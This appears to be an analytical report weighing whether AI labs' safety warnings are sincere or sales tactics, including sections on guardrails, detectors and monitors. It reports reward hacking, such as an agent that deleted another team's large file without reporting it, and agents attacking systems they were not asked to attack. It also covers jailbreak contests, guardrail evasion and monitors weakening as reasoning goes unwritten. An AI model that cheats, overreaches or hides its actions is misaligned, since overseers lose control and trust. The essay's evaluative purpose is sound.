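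This claim is about benefit, and the share price supports it in the case of the encryption scare. Her description of the scare as hot air is less well supported, because Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their confidential findings on the day the essay appeared. Anthropic may also have stayed silent because it needed to keep those findings secret, but an outsider can't tell whether that was the reason or whether the company was happy to see its shares rise.

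Tufekci also says the labs stressed existential risk to the Biden White House, switched to themes that suit business under President Trump, and will probably adapt their pitch again for the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027. If the labs fit their warnings to their audience rather than the evidence, that would be a reason to doubt the warnings. Amodei's call for slower AI development is an important case that doesn't fit this pattern. He made it in September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, and the Trump administration rejected the idea.

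### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all three charges "clearly false". Alexander, a psychiatrist who has written about AI risk for years, argues that experts who don't work for big AI companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

#### Researchers outside the companies

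To support the first reason, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

The wording covers more than extinction. A researcher who expects machines to take over and keep people comfortable would count as worried, so the result doesn't mean that half of researchers see a 10% chance that everyone dies. Small changes in wording also move the answers. In the 2023 round of the survey, the median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing such an outcome, and 10% for people's inability to control AI causing it. Losing control is only one way for AI advances to end badly, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Evidently many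 people don't have a settled number in mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an average of 16.2% for the broader question, about AI advances, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average well above the median.

Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, as with victims in the cybercrime surveys. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, sent the 2023 round to 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. Suppose that 35% of researchers are worried, and that 20% of the worried reply but only 10% of the others do. Of 1,000 people invited, 350 are worried and 650 are not, so the survey gets 70 worried replies and 65 unworried ones, and 52% of researchers appear to be worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme case, because it put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend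 a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their average answer was about 50%.

But the AI Impacts surveys recruit people for having published papers, regardless of their views on safety, and even 35% would be far too many for the claim that only sellers are worried to be true. The surveys are weaker support for "just as concerned", which would require comparing company staff with everyone else. They also can't rule out that academics picked up their fear from the companies, or that academics too like to think their field is important.

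The survey is only modest evidence that the danger is real, because people who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting its effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so some may be worried without having heard the best objections, or unworried without having heard the argument. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced models.

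Alexander also names individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about AI's dangers. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years until 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. If selling AI made people predict doom, LeCun should be the most worried of the three, though three people prove little about a profession.

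#### What Amodei said before Anthropic

Alexander's second reason depends mostly on Amodei, and his earliest evidence is a 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that feared superintelligent AI, had invited three outsiders to discuss its strategy. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, was one of them. The institute edited and paraphrased the conversation before publishing it.

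The transcript shows that in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei knew the argument for extinction risk and took it seriously enough to spend an afternoon on it. But he was taking part in a debate about an organisation's strategy, not issuing a warning, so "the exact same warnings" overstates what he did then. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) dates his move into AI to 2014 and his work on its risks to 2016. That year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. It said that researchers didn't need to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss accidents usefully.

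The evidence from 2017 is stronger. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety, and he talked about persuading AI organisations to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, the former public-interest lawyer Page Hedley, who proposed that a coalition of labs work with an international body to avoid an arms race. By Hedley's account in *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 proposal resembles the one Hedley presented when Amodei had no company of his own to protect.

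Sam Altman, too, had published his fear of superhuman AI in 2015. In May of that year, he emailed Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit. A private message is usually better evidence of belief than a press release, but Altman was trying to win over Musk, who was already afraid of AI.

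These records make it very unlikely that the leaders invented the fear to sell products they didn't yet have. The leaders may still have exaggerated it since, and a belief someone has held for ten years can be wrong.

#### Would the plot be good business?

History supports Alexander's third reason. Companies whose products cause harm normally deny it, and Purdue played down addiction just as DuPont played down damage to the ozone layer. Warnings also alarm customers and voters. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A government that comes to see a product as a matter of national security may also restrict who can buy it. American export controls led Anthropic to shut off access to new models in June 2026.

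The AI companies' own advertising is also evidence of their motives. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they presented it as a source of empowerment and efficiency, useful for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If the companies thought that doom sold the product, they would presumably have tried it in their advertising.

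Alexander's argument shows that warnings of doom are a poor way to sell chatbots to families. Investors, governments and recruits may respond differently. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down. Companies can also follow bad strategies. Perhaps the argument establishes at most that the warnings would be a gamble for a company interested only in money.

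### Conduct that costs the speaker

Anyone can say AI is dangerous, so people's sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo didn't know that when he refused.

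Alexander says that Coxon also probably gave up millions. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. New employees at American technology companies usually receive no shares until they have stayed for a year, so Coxon probably gave up shares he had not yet earned. Giving them up was still expensive, and would be an odd thing to do to raise the company's share price.

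Coxon wrote that many executives choose milder words for the press than they use in private, where he has heard the same people express fear. This is the reverse of the fraud cases that reached the courts, in which sellers told customers more than they believed. Coxon is only one witness, and a campaigner, but internal messages could confirm or refute his account, and a lawsuit may one day make them public.

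Companies have also lost business over some of their positions. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's report on Anthropic's request for a rehearing. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic cared about those two uses, since it could have kept the customer by giving way. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic believes AI could cause extinction, because a company could object to surveillance and still think there was no such risk.

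Amodei also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Restricting Mythos to selected partners is a plausible example, but only Anthropic knows how much it would otherwise have earned, and the restriction brought it much attention.

### Conduct that points the other way

Karpf thinks that the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is genuine but matters less to him than his ambitions, writing that "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Before its share sale, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that it could compete for more than $30 trillion in revenue. It sold the shares in November, two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI has also been planning a share sale.

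The companies have also loosened their safety promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals were doing. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. A promise that lapses when a competitor misbehaves gives the public the least protection during a race between companies, when it is most needed.

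The usual defence is that a careful company does more good by joining the AI race than by staying out. If, for example, the risk of catastrophe were 10% with Anthropic and 11% without it, somebody who sincerely fears AI should keep the company going. But if Anthropic made its rivals hurry, so that the risk would be 9% without it, the same person should close it down. Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point. Amodei admits the tension, writing that a leading company has more influence on the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Even well-meaning people are badly placed to estimate this effect when their fortunes depend on the answer.

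Racing, share sales and weaker promises show that belief in the danger hasn't led the companies to give up the race, but they don't show that the leaders are lying. The public therefore shouldn't expect sincerity alone to restrain the companies. On the separate question of whether AI is dangerous, Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat and so can't form a plan to get rid of humanity. Whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on AI executives' financial interests.

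### The call to "pace the frontier"

The charge about rules is easier to check than the others because the companies have published what they want. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's position that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

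Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned this into a plan in September. He proposed it because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He defines "pacing" as taking enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not as a halt to training.

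| Step | Who would have to act | Progress by the end of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Every leading AI company | Anthropic had started; a White House accord recommended similar steps |
| Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Leading AI companies in democratic countries, with help from governments | Amodei had outlined a possible law |
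| International coordination | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian governments, above all China's | The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents |

In November, Amodei published a five-part outline of a law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general power to pace development. He still rejects a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

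A law like those Anthropic has supported before would burden small start-ups less than the usual argument about fixed costs suggests. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies just behind Anthropic have more reason to complain. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival and the law makes each company wait 90 days before releasing a new model. Anthropic keeps its four-month lead, and the rival can no longer catch up by testing less.

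An American law limiting the speed of AI development would not bind Chinese developers, so by itself it would help them. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while keeping American export controls, which restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors. So Karpf has a point that Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic. He is less convincing when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and later outlined a law.

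Karpf's better objection to the evaluators is practical: they would sit beside Anthropic employees and do similar work for perhaps a fifth of the pay, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. Without such a requirement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

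#### Why don't they slow down by themselves?

Tufekci asks why Anthropic and OpenAI need a law at all, since they are the frontier and can pace it themselves if they are worried. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* reply that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but loses if it slows while the others race. It adds that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that labs and policymakers fear handing the lead to China. One expert told CNA in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

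An agreement among the labs might also be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", and warns that the antitrust problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. A company can still slow down on its own without anybody's permission.

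How long a lab can wait by itself depends on its lead. In the example above, Anthropic has a four-month lead, so it could wait 90 days and still be a month ahead. According to Parekh, it did slow down for six weeks, less than the 60 to 90 days it was asking the law to require of everyone. That would leave it about two and a half months ahead, so Tufekci is right that a leading lab can delay briefly without falling behind. But Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, which a lab with that lead can't provide alone. After four months, somebody else would be building the most advanced models, perhaps with fewer precautions.

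An AI lab's support for a rule that binds all labs is weak evidence of its motive. A lab that sincerely fears AI wants its rivals to slow down too, because their models are as dangerous as its own, while a lab that cares only about money wants the rule because it protects its lead. Without such a rule, the first lab would give up some of its lead to improve safety, and the second would keep all of it.

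## Tests of whether AI safety products work

A company may sincerely fear attacks on AI systems and still sell a filter that stops few of them. Finding out whether a product works requires testing it, and the test's design can make the product look much better or worse.

### What a test has to measure

Suppose a vendor offers a bank a guardrail for its customer-service chatbot. The vendor sends 1,000 harmful requests through the guardrail and reports that it blocked 950, a *catch rate* of 95%. That figure means little by itself, because a guardrail that blocked every message would score 100%. The bank also needs the *false-positive rate*, here the share of harmless messages that the guardrail blocks. If the chatbot gets 100,000 harmless messages a day and the guardrail blocks 1% of them, 1,000 go unanswered.

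The bank should also ask what would happen without the product, since chatbots already refuse many harmful requests. If the bank's model would have refused 930 of the 1,000 on its own, and the model and guardrail together stop 960, the guardrail cuts the number that succeed from 70 to 40. That may be worth paying for, but the benefit is much smaller than a buyer would expect from the 95% figure.

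Another question is who ran the test and who paid for it. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees 6%. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had not done any paid evaluations.

Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers evaluators' staff who currently work for the developer, but not those who have just left or hope to join. When the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic before its share sale, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to that question. The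 scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's cases show conflicts of interest, not false results, but buyers can't tell how a conflict affected a test whose details are private.

### Guardrails and determined attackers

Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that determined attackers defeat the guardrails vendors sell. He ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attempts to trick language models. He describes a typical sale, in an account he admits is partly speculative. A company's head of security hears that attackers can manipulate chatbots and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's chatbot and shows that the chatbot can produce hate speech or bad advice. The alarmed customer asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches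 almost every attack.

Unlike Office Depot's virus scan, this one gives true results. But Schulhoff says the automated tools succeed against every current language model, so a customer can't tell from the result whether it is in more danger than any other. The result also doesn't show that a successful attack would do any harm. A chatbot with no access to company data can only produce text, and anyone who wants that text can get it from another model. Schulhoff estimates that attacks of this kind don't matter in 99% of cases, but he gives no count to support the figure. A chatbot that insults customers can also embarrass its owner, even if another model would produce the same insults.

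His main technical complaint is that vendors usually test a guardrail against a fixed list of attacks written for other models. A real attacker sees what the guardrail blocks and tries something else. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested guardrails and other defences against attackers who adapted in this way, and found that the defences failed far more often than their makers had reported. Independent testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have also found that skilled and persistent attackers usually get past such defences, though some defences take much more effort to beat than others.

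Vendors reply that no security product is perfect and that combining several imperfect ones still lowers the risk. For example, if a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and a second check misses 10% of those, 1% get through. But if both checks rely on similar language models and miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

Repeated attempts also matter, so a guardrail that is nearly useless alone can be fairly useful alongside a limit on attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

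Schulhoff rejects the argument that guardrails make attackers give up, because participants in his live contests kept going. This is weak evidence about criminals, since contestants have chosen to spend their time breaking guardrails, whereas a thief can look for an easier target. His warning that guardrails make buyers overconfident is more convincing. Suppose a guardrail cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack on an AI agent from 10% to 2%. If the agent has access to $10,000 of the company's money, the expected yearly loss falls from $1,000 to $200. But if the company then feels safe enough to give the agent access to $100,000, the expected loss rises to $2,000.

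The clearest danger is to agents that can act on instructions hidden in the text they read. Schulhoff recommends ordinary security measures, such as not giving an agent permission to send email if it only needs to summarise it. He also described an attack that he thought would defeat CaMeL, a design that restricts what agents can do with untrusted text, but in February 2026 he added a correction saying that the attack doesn't work against the original version. That kind of defence is therefore stronger than he had thought, though it works by limiting the agent rather than by recognising attacks.

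Schulhoff also has a financial interest. His essay advises companies to find somebody who understands AI security deeply, and ends by advertising his courses, private attack testing and advice. A company that cancels its guardrail contract could spend the money on these instead. That interest doesn't account for the joint paper's findings, since the labs whose researchers took part don't profit from his courses.

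Some buyers object to paying for guardrails. Bolander (2026), in *Why Every AI Tool Comes With a PR Nightmare Waiting to Happen*, complains that companies pay once for AI agents and again to keep them under control. But if Schulhoff is right that even the best-funded labs can't make a model fully resistant to manipulation, the labs have no complete fix to include with their models, and a start-up that says it sells one is making a claim the labs can't make.

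### Detectors and false accusations

OpenAI released a free tool for recognising AI-written text in January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own figures, the tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Detectors have improved a lot since then. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and on AI-written versions of them. The best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on passages of medium length or longer. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still catch most AI-written text. The free detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. When the economists put AI text through a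 tool meant to disguise it, Pangram still caught most of it, but GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed about half. It is therefore no longer true in general that detectors don't work, but a buyer needs test results for the particular product on text from current models.

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when few people are cheating. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It correctly flags 450 essays and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 honest ones, so about 30% of its 640 accusations are false. A teacher who hears that the detector has a 2% false-positive rate might assume that an accused student is 98% likely to be guilty, when the right figure is about 70%.

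With the detector unchanged, the reliability of its accusations varies with how common cheating is:

| AI-written essays among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |

Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising the catch rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest essays instead of 2%, it would make about 48 false accusations in the example with 500 AI-written essays, or under 10% of all its accusations. OpenAI's withdrawn tool would have correctly flagged 130 of those 500 essays and wrongly flagged 855 honest ones, so 87% of its accusations would have been false.

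A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. If the chance is 2% per essay and errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has about a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, errors probably fall repeatedly on the same students. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors a set of English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of them. Those detectors are old now, but a detector's false-positive rate can still be much higher for some groups of writers than its average.

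A school can check a detector for false positives itself by running it on essays its students wrote before 2020, when hardly anyone could have used AI. Any flag on those essays is almost certainly false. The same check would be useful for a detector whose seller also offers a service that rewrites flagged text, since every false positive could bring that company a customer.

Detectors of fake audio and video are harder to test, because they may do well on the fakes they were trained on and badly on new ones. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The best freely available detectors scored 45–50% lower than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts. A firm that sells both voice cloning and detection can easily test its detector on fakes made with its own software,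 but its customers will also receive fakes made with other software.

A larger share of a detector's flags would be wrong at a bank than at a school, because fake calls are rare. If 100 of a million calls use cloned voices and the detector is as accurate as the one for essays, it correctly flags 90 calls and wrongly flags nearly 20,000. Blocking every flagged call would be absurd, but asking each of those callers one more security question might be reasonable, so the same detector can be good enough for one use and not for another.

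### Gray Swan's table of cheating agents

Buyers of AI agents have had few outside tests to consult. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations. At the start of December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 tests.

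One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the job properly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

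OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's two best models each cheated in 4.1%. SpaceX's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

Small gaps between scores may be due to chance, though the largest are far too big for that. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is therefore hardly distinguishable from Astra. Buyers whose agents do work very different from the 25 scenarios might also see very different rates of cheating.

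Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the scores harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether a scenario is fair. Gray Swan also sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when buyers learn that agents misbehave. It apparently grades its own product too, since the tracker's list of changes mentions a result for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". But other testers have confirmed that cheating is a real problem. CyberScoop reports that in AISI's tests, models attacked unrelated systems or searched for the answers, and more capable models were not more likely to cheat. The researchers thought the cause was how developers train their models, which would fit the wide differences in Gray Swan's table.

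Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, and one of them provides some evidence on whether imperfect protection is worth having. Over twelve days in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%. Schulhoff is right that every model breaks, but some make an attacker work much harder, as the vendors say. The contest tested safeguards in the models themselves, though, so it didn't show whether adding a separate guardrail would make the same difference.

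### When a demonstration is an advertisement

Some security companies show what they can do by breaking into somebody else's systems. Cathedral, a start-up, did this to Anthropic in October 2026. Its four founders had worked at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting agency once led by Elon Musk. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral used a programme under which Anthropic lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them. Its AI agents got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

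Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they never reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the trained parameters). It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that the exposed systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

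Both companies had an interest in how the story was told. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral, which sells security tools to companies and the government, had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. At least three federal agencies had hired it. An unnamed Trump administration official helped Cathedral's case by saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

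*The Washington Post* asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网's summary, he thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that many companies have trouble securing outside software, and that Anthropic could have handled it better. Cognition competes with Anthropic in coding tools, so it has an interest in the matter. But the weakness was clearly real, since Anthropic itself had confirmed the intrusion and closed the way in.

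The most quotable figure, "under 12 hours", is less informative because it leaves out an earlier failure. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If that took three days, the whole attempt took about three and a half days. Knowing about the failure also helps anyone deciding where to spend money on defence. The same problem arises if a company tests 20 targets and publishes only the one it broke into.

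A single intrusion is also too little evidence for a buyer to decide whether to hire Cathedral. It shows that the company's agents could find a way in, but not whether an ordinary security tester would have found the same weakness for less money, or whether Cathedral's products would have prevented the intrusion. To answer those questions, a buyer would need a comparison with other testers on the same systems, including each tester's failures and costs.

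Another demonstration came a few days after Anthropic's shares began trading in November. The security firm Alt Security told *Newsweek* that it had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) notes in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, and that some of the flaws were in Amazon's software. The timing and Anthropic's name helped the story get attention. But software makers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had described publicly. Those fixes are better evidence that the flaws were real than the researchers' own warnings, because the software makers had no reason to repair flaws that didn't exist. The story advertised Alt Security,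 but users also learned from it about something they needed to fix.

### Monitors that look inside the model

Developers check on AI agents mostly by reading their output, including their written reasoning. This works only if an agent writes down what it is really doing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic expects these checks to get harder, because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

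One alternative is to monitor the numerical activity inside a model, using methods from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. Anthropic is therefore conceding that the usual way of checking its models may get worse and that the alternative still needs work, so users have a reason to keep their other precautions.

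Companies that sell this technology can sound more confident. Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, published *Models know when they're reward hacking* in September 2026. The paper reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating and that detectors can pick it up in real time and at scale. This doesn't contradict Lindsey, because a monitor could recognise one kind of misbehaviour well and still miss others. But a buyer who reads only the title, which continues "and we can catch them at scale", could easily take it as a broader promise. *Technical primer* (2026), published by AISI, a government body that doesn't sell monitors, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

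Like essay detectors, monitors can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs by an agent that cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's test, it would correctly flag 72 and wrongly flag 198, so 73% of its alarms would be false. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate, only about 1% of alarms would be false. The less an agent cheats, the more time its owner spends investigating false alarms, and the more tempting it becomes to ignore the alarms.

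The danger these products address is real, which is enough to support a market in weak ones. A vendor can demonstrate the danger in an afternoon by tricking a customer's chatbot, but proving that a guardrail or monitor reduces it takes far longer. That proof requires attackers who adapt, a count of false alarms and a comparison with cheaper precautions. A company that has already decided to use AI agents may buy whatever is available without waiting for it. As in Grigg's silver bullet markets, the vendor may not know how well the product works either.

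## Criteria for telling a real safety market from a manufactured one

Patients and governments have also had to judge warnings from people who profit from them. Critics of drug marketing and of cybersecurity policy have tried to describe how sellers manufacture demand for protection, and people in each field have objected to their accounts.

### Widening the boundaries of an illness

Moynihan, Heath and Henry (2002), in *Selling sickness*, defined disease mongering as "widening the boundaries of treatable illness" to expand the market for treatments. They described informal alliances of drug-company staff, doctors and patient groups that run "disease awareness" campaigns. These campaigns tend to present a condition as widespread, serious and treatable, and to play down the possibility that it will clear up by itself or that people can learn to cope with it. Moynihan and colleagues allowed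 that everyone involved might have honourable motives.

The illness is usually real for some people. *Giving Legs to Restless Legs* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2006) discusses restless legs syndrome, a compelling urge to move one's legs. It disables some people, but for many others it is a passing, everyday experience. People with mild symptoms who seek treatment may get only a label, some anxiety and side effects.

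Suppose a drug helps 30 of every 100 severely affected patients and harms 10 of every 100 people who take it. If only 100 severely affected patients take it, it helps 30 and harms 10. If a campaign then persuades another 900 people to take it, all with mild symptoms that it can't help, the drug still helps 30 but harms 100. This can happen even if every statement about the severe form of the illness is true.

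James Phelps, a doctor who taught colleagues to recognise bipolar disorder, objected to the idea of disease mongering. In *Confessions of a Disease Monger* (2006), Phelps admitted taking drug companies' money for this teaching, and used the money to treat patients who had little money or no insurance. Hundreds of people had written to thank Phelps for explaining their long-standing symptoms, and Phelps could recall no complaints from people who felt misled. Phelps also pointed out that Moynihan had a book to sell.

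Patients' gratitude is weak evidence that they needed treatment, since Office Depot's customers were often happy with repairs they may not have needed. But Phelps was right that taking the money doesn't settle whether the diagnosis is correct. In *The Fight against Disease Mongering*, Moynihan and Henry (2006) conceded that an adequate working definition of disease mongering "remains elusive".

One reason is that many illnesses lie on a scale. SkepDoc, a site about medical claims, discusses an accusation that the drug company Merck invented osteopenia, a mild loss of bone density, to sell its drug Fosamax. Severe bone loss leads to hip fractures, which often kill, and many survivors never walk again. Doctors have to draw a line somewhere, and a seller's preferred line isn't necessarily wrong. *How to distinguish medicalization from over-medicalization?* therefore treats commercial interest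 only as a hint. In one of its examples, people came to see male-pattern baldness as a problem after advertisements and news releases about its psychological effects, backed by studies that a drug company had funded. But the paper also counts removing the shame from a condition as a benefit, and drug advertising sometimes does that.

### Threat inflation

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) took the term "threat inflation" from political science, where it means that elites raise concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Brito and Watkins thought this was happening with cyber war and asked for evidence the public could check.

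Much of the evidence did not hold up. Officials said that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers anywhere from hundreds of thousands to 360 million times a day. But a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, so the count doesn't measure break-ins. A bestselling book blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, but the utility company, the grid operator and the regulator had each investigated and attributed the blackout to soot and dust on the insulators.

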